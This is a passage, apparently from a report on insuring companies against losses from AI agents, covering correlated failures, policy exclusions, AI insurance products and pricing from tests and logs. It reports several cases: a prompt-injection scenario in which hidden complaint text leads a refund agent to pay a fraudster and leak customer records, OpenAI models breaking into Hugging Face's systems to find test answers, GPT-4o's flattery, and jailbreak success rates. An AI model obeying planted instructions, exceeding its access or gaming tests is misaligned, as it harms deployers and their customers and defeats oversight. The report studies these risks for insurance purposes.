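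Nearly all of that increase pays for an event that adds only about $3,100 to each company's expected loss. If the insurer excluded the shared failure, it could charge about $17,100. So insurers have a strong reason to exclude such events even if they think they are unlikely.

The correlation alone doesn't determine how much capital an insurer needs. All three rows below have the same expected loss and the same correlation of 0.05.

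| How often the shared failure strikes | Claims in that year | Claims in other years | Funds needed to pay in 199 years out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year in 10 | $1.1 billion | $96 million | $1.2 billion |
| 1 year in 100 | $3.3 billion | $169 million | $3.3 billion |
| 1 year in 500 | $7.2 billion | $186 million | $0.2 billion |

In the last case, the insurer could meet its solvency target with about $220 million but would go bankrupt when the failure came. Its losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but make up a substantial part of the long-run cost.

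A single company's losses can have a heavy tail too. If a loss ten times as large is only about 32 times as rare, the variance is infinite and the formula above no longer applies. The insurer would then need about 1,000 times as many policies, instead of the usual 100, to make the average loss ten times as predictable. Policy limits fix this by capping each claim, but thousands of companies could still claim up to their limits at the same time.

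### How one cause could reach many agents

Trout and colleagues report that the model providers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google serve over 80 percent of deployments, and that three cloud companies supply about 60 percent of the computing that agents run on. A single failure would probably affect fewer than 80 percent of deployments. If the three model providers had equal shares, a fault at one would affect about 27 percent, and a fault in only one of its models would affect fewer.

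The most familiar shared failure is an outage. Guy Carpenter's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described an AI vendor as a single point of failure for all its customers, whether its model goes down or an attacker compromises it. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* puts the losses from a November 2025 outage at a large technology company at $5 billion to $15 billion, though this is not an estimate of insured losses from agents.

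Deployers can also lose a model because somebody withdraws it. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum recount in *AI Catastrophe Risk* how the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model in June 2026, three days after release. Anthropic released it again on 1 July with new safeguards. Few businesses could have come to depend on the model in three days, but withdrawing an established model could stop agents at thousands of companies.

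A model can malfunction without an outage. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. A similar update might make customer-service agents slightly too willing to grant refunds. Every retailer's system would still appear to work, so none would switch to a backup, and the losses would grow until someone checked the accounts.

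Shared tools create the same exposure. Researchers found a flaw that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce and could have leaked customer records. According to Trout and colleagues, security researchers discovered most documented flaws of this kind before anyone exploited them at scale.

One attack might also work on agents that share no supplier. Researchers have demonstrated inputs that get past many models' safeguards, planted instructions that spread from agent to agent, and flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. These remain proofs of concept, and none has caused a major loss.

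Agents could also cause losses by reacting to one another. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents built on similar models and overlapping data may settle on the same strategy without their owners agreeing to it. If many retailers' purchasing agents responded to a rumoured shortage by ordering the same goods, they could create the shortage. The closest real case that Trout and colleagues give is much milder. In 2023 users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into acting evil and posted the results, which the chatbot then found online, making the behaviour easier to bring out again. Experiments have produced other failures among interacting agents, but none has lasted long or caused catastrophic losses. Many such losses might not lead to claims, since insurers don't usually pay for a bad purchase.

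A court could raise losses everywhere without any technical failure. If it ruled that deployers owed customers more for agents' mistakes, and the average claim rose by half, the insurer of the 10,000 companies would expect to pay $300 million a year instead of $200 million. The insurer could raise its prices at the next renewal, but it would still have to pay the larger claims on policies it had already sold. Trout and colleagues say that unpredicted changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

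### Backups, different models and fast patching

Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup with a second model provider, but they cite no survey. A backup should help in an outage, as long as the two providers don't depend on the same cloud. It helps much less when a model is making mistakes that nobody has noticed.

Insurance could be cheaper if companies used different models. Suppose the 10,000 companies split evenly between two models, each with its own 1-in-100 yearly chance of a shared failure. The insurer would need only about half as much capital, and the premium would fall from $44,900 to about $32,300. An insurer could pass some of this saving on to customers that choose the less common model.

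The saving depends on the two models failing independently. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can be correlated even across providers. One possible reason, according to Ed Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, is that models may become more alike when developers train them to do well on the same benchmarks.

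Trout and colleagues also argue that fast patching limits hidden risk, because developers replace much of the technology every few months. This makes asbestos-style liability, in which harm builds up unseen for decades, less likely. But fast updates spread new flaws quickly too, as happened with the change to GPT-4o.

Warnings about accumulation often come from companies that could gain business from them. Guy Carpenter, Gallagher Re and Aon all arrange reinsurance, and all three have warned insurers about accumulation. Bolivar reports Gallagher Re's warning in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, and Visavadia (2026) reports Aon's in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*. The danger may be real, but these warnings don't show how large it is.

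### NotPetya, CrowdStrike and modelled catastrophes

Insurers have already paid for large computer failures with a single cause. NotPetya, destructive malware that spread worldwide in June 2017, cost them about $3 billion. A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and cost insurers between $0.4 billion and $1.5 billion. Trout points out that cyber insurers' loss ratio was only 32.4 percent in 2017, and that early reports showed no large rise in premiums after the CrowdStrike failure. He concludes that insurers price catastrophic cyber risk fairly well.

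NotPetya is weak evidence for this. Most of its losses fell on policies that weren't written for cyber risk, according to Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake*, so the loss ratio on cyber policies was low mainly because other parts of the industry paid.

The CrowdStrike outage is a better test, but insurers were lucky with the timing. Georgiou (2024) notes in *Triple threat* that the update went out during the day in Asia-Pacific and a fix was available before the American working day began. Many cyber policies also pay only for outages that last longer than a waiting period, typically 10 to 12 hours at the insurer Beazley. A short outage at a model provider might likewise cost insurers little, but a waiting period would not protect them from agents that keep running and send money to the wrong people.

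Models of cyber catastrophes produce much larger losses than either event.

| Source | Event | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Study reported in 2019 | Worst year in 100 | $14.6 billion insured |
| Same study | Long outage at a leading cloud provider | $14.3 billion insured |
| Coalition, 2023 | Worst year in 250, United States | $30 billion insured |
| Georgiou, 2024 | Malicious update to widely used software | About $28 billion insured |
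| Georgiou, 2024 | Malware that spreads by itself | About $35 billion insured |
| Georgiou, 2024 | Attack on selected industries | About $13 billion insured |
| Lloyd's and Cambridge, 2023 | Attack on a major payments system | $3.5 trillion to the world economy over five years |

The 2019 figures come from Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019), and Trout cites Coalition's. Lloyd's $3.5 trillion figure is an average over three levels of severity, which range from $2.6 trillion to $16 trillion according to PropertyCasualty360's *Cyberattack on major payment system could cause $3.5T loss, Lloyd's says* (2023). It measures lost economic output, most of which insurers wouldn't cover, so it can't be compared with the other figures.

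Georgiou's model, built by Beazley, Munich Re and Gallagher Re, is the clearest example of how such numbers are calculated. It applies each attack to 20,000 made-up policies that resemble the real market. An attack must succeed at four stages, from getting into a company's systems to doing damage there. At each stage, the model multiplies the share of companies exposed by the share where the attack succeeds. This gives the attack's footprint, the proportion of companies it seriously disrupts. The model then estimates each company's loss, mostly from the length of the outage, and applies the policy's deductible and limit.

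The number of companies hit affects insured losses more than the damage at each company does. Increasing that number by 50 percent raised insured losses by 50 percent, while making outages 50 percent longer raised them by less. The attack on selected industries caused the longest outages but the smallest total insured loss, because it hit fewer companies and policy limits capped what each could claim.

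Even the worst scenario would cost about two and a half times a year's premiums, and Georgiou judges that the market would survive it. The three companies chose values close to the worst they thought technically possible. But they also hoped to attract more capital to cyber insurance, so they had an interest in a result that looked survivable. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios because they saw no objective way to do so. An insurer can therefore use the results to test whether it would survive, but not to set a premium.

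### Putting numbers on an agent failure

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues called for modelling firms to start building scenarios of this kind for AI, with loss estimates for the worst year in 100 or 250. They suggest that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown, though this is an illustration with no defined event or probability. Laux and his co-authors at CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models, sort AI failures into six families, one of which covers compromised, withdrawn and broken models, but they give no loss figures.

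An insurer could start with Georgiou's method. Suppose 30 percent of the 10,000 companies use a certain provider, half of those run the faulty model, a fifth of those let their agents do something that could cost $1 million, and attackers reach a tenth of those before the provider fixes the fault. The failure then causes 30 claims, which the insurer would hardly notice among the 200 it expects each year. If each of the four shares is twice as high, the failure causes 480 claims.

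Insurers know little about some of these shares. Laux and colleagues explain that an outside scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude models, but can't easily show what the company uses them for.

### Does an upstream model failure meet Berliner's criteria?

In 1982 Berliner proposed eight criteria for an insurable risk, which Leung and colleagues condense into the six conditions given earlier. They apply these to the failure of a model that many policyholders depend on. They find that such a failure happens by chance, that policyholders don't cause it, and that providers' incident records make its probability partly assessable. But they also find that it fails the other three conditions, because losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no bound, and no premium would suit both insurers and policyholders. They call independence and affordability the binding constraints.

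Leung and colleagues argue that claims would not be independent because every company using the failed model faces the conditions for a claim at once. That is true of an outage, but many other flaws would hurt only companies whose agents have dangerous permissions, and perhaps only those that attackers reach in time. Pooling would still work well with 30 extra claims, but not with the roughly 3,100 in the first example. Leung and colleagues don't estimate how many companies a flaw would hurt, so they have shown that independence could fail badly, not that it usually would.

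Whether companies can afford the premium also depends on the footprint. Leung and colleagues argue that a premium covering the largest possible correlated loss would exceed what any customer would pay. But each year an insurer charges for the capital it holds against that loss, rather than for the full loss. If the failure caused 480 extra claims once in 100 years, the premium would be about $24,000. Owners who judge a loss by its share of their wealth would pay that if $1 million were about a third of their wealth. They would pay $44,900, the premium when a third of companies claim, only if they stood to lose more than about 85 percent of their wealth. A large insurer could charge less in either case, because the same capital can also back risks such as hurricanes, which are unlikely to strike in the same year.

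Policy limits cap what an insurer can lose, so the finding that the maximum loss has no bound is wrong for insurers, though the harm to society may have no clear limit. If the limit applies to all of a company's claims in a year together, 10,000 policies with $1 million limits can cost at most $10 billion a year. Insurers can also set a lower limit for shared failures. If the insurer paid at most $100,000 per company in the 1-in-100 event, the premium would fall from $44,900 to about $19,700. Leung and colleagues themselves expect limits of this kind to appear early.

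Under the low limit, each company bears 90 percent of its loss in the event it might fear most. The insurer also has much less reason to prevent that event, for example by requiring tested backups. Measures that make agent risk insurable can therefore weaken insurers' incentive to reduce it.

Leung and colleagues also underestimate moral hazard. They reason that policyholders don't control the provider, but policyholders do choose the provider, decide whether to pay for a backup and set their agents' permissions. Full cover for model failures could make them less careful about all three.

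Other sources of money look small compared with the losses from a large shared failure. Investors held about $415 million of publicly traded cyber catastrophe bonds at the start of 2024, roughly 1 percent of the loss in Georgiou's worst scenario. These bonds pay the insurer when a defined event happens, and Leung and colleagues say nobody has agreed on a suitable definition of that event for AI. An insurer might try to recover its payments from the model provider, but so would every other insurer. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the available insurance.

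### Uncertain risks and unlisted ones

Tran describes AI harm as Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can assign reliable probabilities. An insurer can still set a price, but pooling will not protect it if its estimate is wrong for every company. Suppose the chance of a loss at each of the 10,000 companies is either 1 percent or 3 percent, and the insurer considers both equally likely. Even if the companies' losses are otherwise unrelated, the average loss per company will be about $10,000 or about $30,000. The average is then about seven times as uncertain as it would be if the insurer knew the chance was 2 percent.

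One year of claims would settle this question, since the insurer would receive about 100 claims in one case and 300 in the other. It would learn far more slowly about a rare shared failure. If such a failure happens once a century on average, the chance of ten years without one is 90 percent. If it happens once in a thousand years, the chance is 99 percent. A decade without a failure would therefore hardly help the insurer choose between these estimates, although the first implies ten times the expected cost of the second. The models its customers used would also have changed many times during that decade.

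Insurers have sometimes estimated risk well with so little evidence. Trout describes a 1981 study that inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation. The latest official estimate was once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review found the insurers' figure more accurate. A premium also has to pay for capital, so a probability inferred from it may exceed what the insurer believed, but probably not by a factor of 50, the gap between the two estimates. Nuclear insurers also inspected individual reactors, and few insurers can yet examine an AI agent as closely.

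Trout concludes that insurers price risks competently once they recognize them, but fail when they have not thought of a risk. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

The ransomware surge fits this account less well. Trout attributes cyber insurers' heavy losses in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems. But ransomware claims had started to rise in 2019, and insurers already knew about the risk and still charged too little for it. The risk of a failure at a major model provider is now widely recognized too, but insurers may still misprice it.

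Unlisted losses may turn up in policies that nobody associates with AI agents. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) tried to identify some of these losses in advance by listing scenarios for each class of insurance. In one, an AI system's error contaminates drinking water, and accident and health insurers pay the medical bills. In another, an AI system fails at an airport, and travel insurers pay for cancellations. A policy limit caps the payment even if nobody foresaw the cause. But an insurer that adds up only the limits on its AI and cyber policies will underestimate what one failure could cost it.

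## What insurance policies cover and exclude

Most business policies neither name AI losses nor exclude them, which insurers call silent coverage. Trout and colleagues estimate that such policies accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. The estimate is rough, because they also report that many insurers have no data on their AI exposure. Some insurers are now adding exclusions, while others sell affirmative coverage, which expressly names AI losses.

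### One loss and four policies

Suppose a fraudster sends the retailer 500 complaints containing hidden instructions. The agent pays him a $600 refund on each, or $300,000 in all, and emails him the records of 40,000 customers.

The retailer would probably try its cyber policy first. Such policies often cover losses from "unauthorized access" to the policyholder's computers. But the fraudster used the public complaint form, not a stolen password, and the agent used access the retailer had given it, so the insurer could argue that no access was unauthorized. The retailer could answer that nobody authorized the fraudster to see other customers' records. Leung and colleagues treat the question as unsettled, though they expect most prompt injection claims to remain cyber claims. The retailer has a better chance of recovering the cost of the leak than the refunds. Chubb, a large insurer, lists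 privacy events separately from network security failures in its guide to AI risk, so a leak may qualify without a break-in.

A crime policy, which many companies don't have, covers stolen money, including money that someone sends after receiving fraudulent instructions. Here the fraudster deceived software instead of an employee, and the insurer might argue that the policy covers only the deception of people. Insurers and policyholders can disagree about coverage even when the fraudster deceives an employee. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million when criminals impersonated its executives on video calls. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, expects insurers and policyholders to argue over whether such a transfer was voluntary.

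Professional liability insurance pays when clients sue over faulty services. Technology errors and omissions insurance, a version for technology companies, also covers faulty software. The retailer may have neither, but the developer that built its agent probably has the technology version. If the retailer sued, the developer could argue that the retailer had given the agent too much access. The model provider would be a poor target because, according to CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

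General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. It would not cover the refunds, but it could apply if the agent gave a customer dangerous instructions for installing a heater and the house burned down.

The cyber claim is weaker without the fraudster. If the agent refunds every doubtful complaint to save time, there is no intruder, just as there was none at PocketOS. Zhu (2026) stresses in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that agents can cause large losses without any network breach. Some cyber policies also cover accidental outages, but this coverage might pay only for lost sales, not for mistaken refunds. CSIS adds that coverage can depend on how a policy defines "user". If the definition is an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does.

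The retailer's payout could also depend on whether the refunds count as one event or many. Suppose its policy has a $25,000 deductible for each event. If the 500 refunds are one event, the insurer pays $275,000. If they are 500 events of $600 each, it pays nothing. Policies contain aggregation clauses to settle this, but the clauses were written for physical events and group losses by how close they are in time and place. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should specify what makes several failures one event, such as a shared flaw in the data.

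### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market. They listed 55 AI threats, mostly from security catalogues, and 26 insurance items: 14 AI products or additions to existing policies, six ordinary kinds of policy, and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairs of threat and insurance item, using AI models to help find sources, and then resolved their disagreements.

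| Code | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmatively covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| Not applicable or no public position | 969 | |

They derived four tiers from these codes. The first contains threats that several products expressly cover, such as false AI output, copyright infringement and leaks of sensitive information. The second contains threats that policies mostly don't mention, including employees' unauthorized use of AI. The third contains threats that insurers actively exclude. The fourth contains three problems that ordinary insurance handles badly: false claims to investors about a company's AI, the failure of a widely used model, and agents that combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication.

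The retailer's agent has that last combination, which no product in the study expressly covers or excludes. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the three powers before looking for insurance, since the danger comes from how the company set up its agent.

The 52.7 percent figure is a poor measure of how well companies are covered. AI products make up 14 of the 26 items, so affirmative codes were likely to be common, and four products account for 137 of the 243 affirmative codes. The count also gives the same weight to a policy that few companies buy as to one that thousands have. Standard exclusions that any American insurer can adopt received three "excluded" codes, while one insurer's broader exclusion received 39.

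Leung and colleagues also rely on public statements for their coding. If an insurer states on its website that a product covers false AI output, they code it as affirmative, even though the contract might contain conditions that defeat a claim. They call their affirmative count an upper bound.

A table by the broker Aon, which the Geneva Association adapted and CSIS reproduces, shows much less coverage. It pairs 14 AI risks with eight ordinary kinds of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. It leaves out specialist AI products, and many of the 90 are probably losses the policy was never meant to cover, such as employment discrimination under a cyber policy.

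The market also doesn't concentrate on the threats that cause the most reported trouble. Leung and colleagues compared their list with 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products cover model drift, in which a model gradually becomes less accurate, but none of the incidents involved it. Three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. However, drift may cause losses that never make the news, and insurers may reasonably prefer risks they can measure.

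### The main exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard policy wording for American insurers. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.
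- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies on products and completed work.

ISO defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. The retailer's agent fits this definition because it writes replies, even if the harm comes from something else it does. But these exclusions would hardly affect the retailer's loss, since general liability insurance would not have replaced the refunds anyway. They matter more for agents that could cause injuries or fires.

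W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is much broader and applies to liability insurance for directors and officers, professionals, and people who manage money for others. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes the exclusion, which removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. The excluded claims include those over promises made by chatbots, products that incorporate AI, and inadequate AI policies or training. The exclusion's definition of AI includes systems that infer predictions or decisions from data, so an ordinary spam filter could count.

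The exclusion applies to AI used "by any person or entity", so Berkley could invoke it when a criminal used AI against a company that used no AI itself. The word "alleged" also means that a company could lose its cover if a customer wrongly blamed AI in a lawsuit. The exclusion makes no exception for companies that secure their agents well.

Other insurers use wording that is narrower in one respect. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" actual or alleged use of generative AI by the policyholder only. Their law firm, Haynes Boone, says the wording comes from an actual policy and that buyers can negotiate such terms. Lawyers who represent policyholders have a reason to emphasize how much coverage an exclusion could remove. American courts generally interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer, so the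 broadest reading may not prevail.

### Approved exclusions and exclusions in use

On 23 April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that US state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026.

Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports a lower figure from Insuraviews, a company that analyses filings. Between January and 21 April, regulators approved just over 41 percent of filings and rejected fewer than 1 percent. This may be compatible with the higher figure, because many filings were probably still pending and some states let insurers use a form without waiting for formal approval. Regulators who objected cited overly broad wording, missing definitions and conflicts with state AI laws.

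About 40 percent of the generative AI exclusions applied to umbrella and excess policies, which pay after another policy reaches its limit. Suppose a company has $1 million of general liability cover and a $10 million umbrella policy, and its agent's advice causes a $5 million injury. If only the umbrella policy excludes AI, the company must pay $4 million itself. With such an exclusion, small claims stay insured, but the deployer pays the part of a large claim above the first policy's limit.

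An approved exclusion may never appear in a customer's policy. AIG has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. Testudo's co-founder predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt ISO's exclusions immediately, but his company sells cover to replace what those exclusions remove. According to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin still did not know in July 2026 how widely insurers would use them. Professional liability insurers seem to have moved further. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 these insurers went from not mentioning AI in their policies to either covering it explicitly or adding absolute exclusions.

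Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI. In August, Reuters reported that the insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies and adapting them to autonomous systems. One issue was whether an AI system can count as an attacker.

In July, in one of that summer's escapes from test environments, OpenAI models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their test. This was plainly unauthorized access, but if Hugging Face's policy had defined an attacker as a person, its insurer could have disputed a claim because no person had ordered the attack. A new definition could settle that question for or against the victim, so a review of the wording does not necessarily mean less cover.

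### Policies that name AI

The table combines descriptions of affirmative products from Leung and colleagues, CSIS and Big “I”.

| Product | Who bears the losses | What it pays for | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Munich Re | A model performing below an agreed level | Separate limit for each guarantee |
| Armilla | Chaucer and Axis Capital | Model errors, agent failures and some regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
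| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Outside insurers | Agents' false output, data leaks and copyright infringement | Up to $50 million, tied to an audit against its AIUC-1 standard |
| Testudo | Lloyd's-backed insurers | Claims by others over AI output | Not for companies that build or customize AI to sell |
| AXA XL cyber endorsement | AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU's AI Act | Not for users of services such as ChatGPT |

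AIUC's customers include ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices and voice agents. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines.

The retailer could buy one of these products and still have large uninsured losses. Testudo's policy covers liability to others, so it might pay customers whose records leaked but would not replace the $300,000 in refunds. AXA XL's endorsement might not apply if the retailer's agent runs on someone else's model. A performance guarantee suits steady inaccuracy better than a rare attack. Suppose the guarantee pays out if the error rate exceeds 1 percent, and the agent handles 100,000 complaints a year with 300 ordinary mistakes. The 500 fraudulent refunds would raise its error rate to 0.8 percent, still too low for a payment.

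Buyers could also dispute the cause of a failure. To limit accumulation risk, Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses from failures of the underlying model. The retailer and its insurer would then have to determine whether a wrong refund came from the model or from the retailer's settings, which is often impossible without detailed logs. The retailer would also have a reason to blame its own settings, because the insurer would cover that mistake but not the model provider's.

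The sellers of these products also differ in how closely they check buyers. AIUC relies on an audit, and Munich Re has evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool whose performance it insures. Testudo advertises that it does not require invasive, time-consuming audits. If deployers prefer the easier application, competition could weaken security checks here as it did in cyber insurance. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while insurers bear most of the losses. This gives them less reason to inspect customers carefully unless they share in the cost of claims.

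Trout and colleagues say even the largest of these limits are only a tenth to a hundredth of what the biggest companies will need. Trout expects the limit on any single claim to be far lower than a policy's total limit.

### Claims and court rulings

It is still unclear how reliably this cover pays claims. Leung and colleagues found no published claims record for any affirmative product. Armilla and AIUC have been selling theirs for less than two years, and Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018 but does not publish its losses. Rosanes cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had AI-related losses, but the survey does not show how many of those losses led to payments.

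Courts have so far given little guidance on the exclusions. In *Arising Out of AI?*, written in December, Lyons (2026) still describes the disputes over them as yet to come. The best-known ruling on a company's AI, against Air Canada, concerned the airline's liability to a customer, not its insurance coverage. It does show the kind of liability an exclusion could remove from coverage, since Berkley's wording expressly names promises made by chatbots.

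### What exclusions do to security

Silent coverage gives the retailer little reason to secure its agent. The insurer doesn't charge for the agent's risk or ask about its permissions, but it might still pay for a loss that an exclusion would rule out.

The earlier retailer and the small developer illustrate the size of this effect. The retailer has $5 million of its own at risk, while the developer could owe $10 million but has only $3 million. Suppose each pays a flat premium and thinks its silent policy has an even chance of covering the whole loss.

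| | Silent coverage | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's security spending | $124,000 | $216,000 |
| Chance of a successful attack on the retailer | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| Developer's security spending | $73,000 | $145,000 |
| Chance of a successful attack on the developer | 11.5% | 8.2% |
| Expected loss left with the developer's victims | $404,000 | $572,000 |

The exclusion makes both companies more careful. The retailer goes back to spending as much on security as its own losses justify. Attacks on the developer succeed less often, but its victims are worse off. Under silent coverage they have an even chance of full compensation, whereas under the exclusion they can never recover more than the developer's $3 million.

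The exclusion has this effect only if the company notices it. A retailer that overlooks a new form at renewal would keep spending $124,000 and bear the whole loss. Small businesses without a risk manager or an attentive broker are the most likely to miss the change.

An insurer that excludes agent failures also has no reason to inspect agents or record why they failed. At first this changes little, because few insurers with silent coverage were doing either. The bigger problem is that the insurer doesn't learn how to price the risk. Trout and colleagues describe exclusions as a market exit with no clear way to return. Exclusions did help create a separate market for cyber insurance, but CSIS estimates that it took about 20 years to mature. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to start buying back the cover they lose, which could help a market for AI insurance mature faster.

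Exclusions could also be conditional. The Insuraviews analysts expect some insurers to restore cover for AI use that a company discloses and an auditor can check. A retailer that wanted its $5 million loss insured would then have to list its agents and show what each one can do. This would give it a much stronger reason to limit the agents' permissions than a 5 percent discount would, provided the insurer checked the information before a claim and not only afterwards.

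## Technical tests and agent logs as a basis for price and enforcement

An insurer must set a price before it can cover companies whose agents pass an audit. Claims data on AI agents are scarce and go out of date quickly, so Trout and colleagues propose testing each agent and basing the price on the results instead.

### Setting a price from tests and usage

The premium starts with the agent's usage multiplied by its failure rate and the loss per failure. The insurer multiplies this by factors for the agent's design and controls, the customer's industry and the risk of correlated losses, then divides by one minus its profit margin. Performance evaluations, in which testers give the agent ordinary work and count its mistakes, supply the failure rate. Red teaming helps show how large a loss could get, for example by measuring how much customer data an attacker can extract.

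Suppose the retailer's agent handles 100,000 complaints a year. In a performance evaluation, it issues a wrong refund in 0.25 percent of cases, and each wrong refund costs $40 on average. The insurer expects 100 attempted attacks a year. A red team succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts, and each successful attack would cost $50,000. Retail counts as an average industry, so its factor is 1.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
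|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 100,000 × 0.25% × $40 | $10,000 |
| Attacks | 100 × 1% × $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss | $10,000 + $50,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% discount for controls | × 0.90 | $54,000 |
| 25% charge for correlated loss | × 1.25 | $67,500 |
| A quarter of the premium for expenses and profit | ÷ 0.75 | $90,000 |

If the retailer capped refunds so that a successful attack cost only $5,000, its premium would fall to $22,500. It would save far more than the $248 in the earlier cyber insurance example.

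The least certain number in this calculation is the 100 attempted attacks. Testers can measure how often the agent makes mistakes, but they can't measure how often criminals will attack the retailer. With 1,000 attempts instead of 100, expected losses from attacks would be $500,000. An insurer could count attempts in its customers' logs, but it would miss any that nobody recognized as attacks.

An insurer that gives a discount for controls can also count the same protection twice. If the red team attacked the agent with its input filter switched on, the 1 percent success rate already reflects the filter. The insurer should reserve discounts for measures the tests don't cover, such as staff who can shut the agent down quickly.

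Usage is also hard to measure well. Trout and colleagues suggest counting requests or tokens, which the model provider could report automatically. But in the comparison of defences described earlier, CaMeL blocked nearly all attacks and used more than three times as many tokens as an undefended agent, so a price per token would make the better-protected agent more expensive to insure. In July 2026, AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The submission lists measures more closely tied to the possible harm, including the number and maximum value of the payments an agent can make, the sensitivity of the records it can read, and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake.

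### How well test results predict losses

Tests are good at identifying bad systems. At the 5.83 percent success rate reported earlier for attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the insurer in the example would expect attacks to cost $291,500 a year. For the Claude models that resisted all 720 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 0.4 percent, which puts the expected cost anywhere from almost nothing to $20,000 a year. The insurer would need many more attempts to price these safer models accurately.

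Even a precise average success rate can mislead an insurer, because the same rate can lead to very different losses. If 1 percent of attacks succeed, each attack might work once in every 100 tries, or ten of the 1,000 attacks that the red team tried might work every time. In the second case, a criminal who found one of those ten could keep using it until somebody noticed, so 100 attempts could cost the retailer $5 million instead of $50,000. An insurer should ask which attacks succeeded and have the testers repeat them.

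Trout and colleagues also want discounts to reflect how robust a defence is. CaMeL separates the user's instructions from untrusted data by design, whereas a filter that looks for suspicious text can miss a new kind of attack. If the insurer passed on the full 99 percent reduction in successful attacks that CaMeL achieved in the earlier comparison, the retailer's $90,000 premium would fall by about $74,000. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to about 25 percent, which would be $22,500 here.

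That difference could decide whether the retailer installs CaMeL, which also cut completed tasks by 58 percent. If the agent saves $100,000 a year in wages, the retailer would lose about $58,000 of those savings, and only the larger discount would justify that loss. A stronger model might complete more tasks with CaMeL installed, and a refund cap would reduce the premium by nearly as much with less disruption.

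A model update can make any test result obsolete. Suppose an update raises the success rate of attacks from 1 to 4 percent, which adds $12,500 a month to expected losses. An insurer that tests once a year would take six months on average to discover the change, by which time the added expected losses would total $75,000. With quarterly tests, it would take six weeks on average, and the total would be about $19,000. Testing after every update would shorten the delay further, provided the insurer knows when updates happen.

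An insurer would have to compare its customers' test scores with their later claims to find out whether the scores predict losses. No seller of affirmative AI cover has published such a comparison.

### Pricing from an agent's own records

Logs show what an agent has done in real use. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes trace-economic underwriting, a method of pricing insurance from logs. A trace is the record of an agent's tool calls and messages during one task.

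Fixed rules convert each trace into an expected loss. They sort the agent's actions into classes such as reading, writing, running code, sending messages, moving money and deleting, then score each action for irreversibility. Reading a file scores 0, a completed payment 0.9 and a permanent deletion 1. Four other scores measure how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task the action happened, and how clearly the logs could tie a loss to it. The action's risk is its irreversibility multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four scores.

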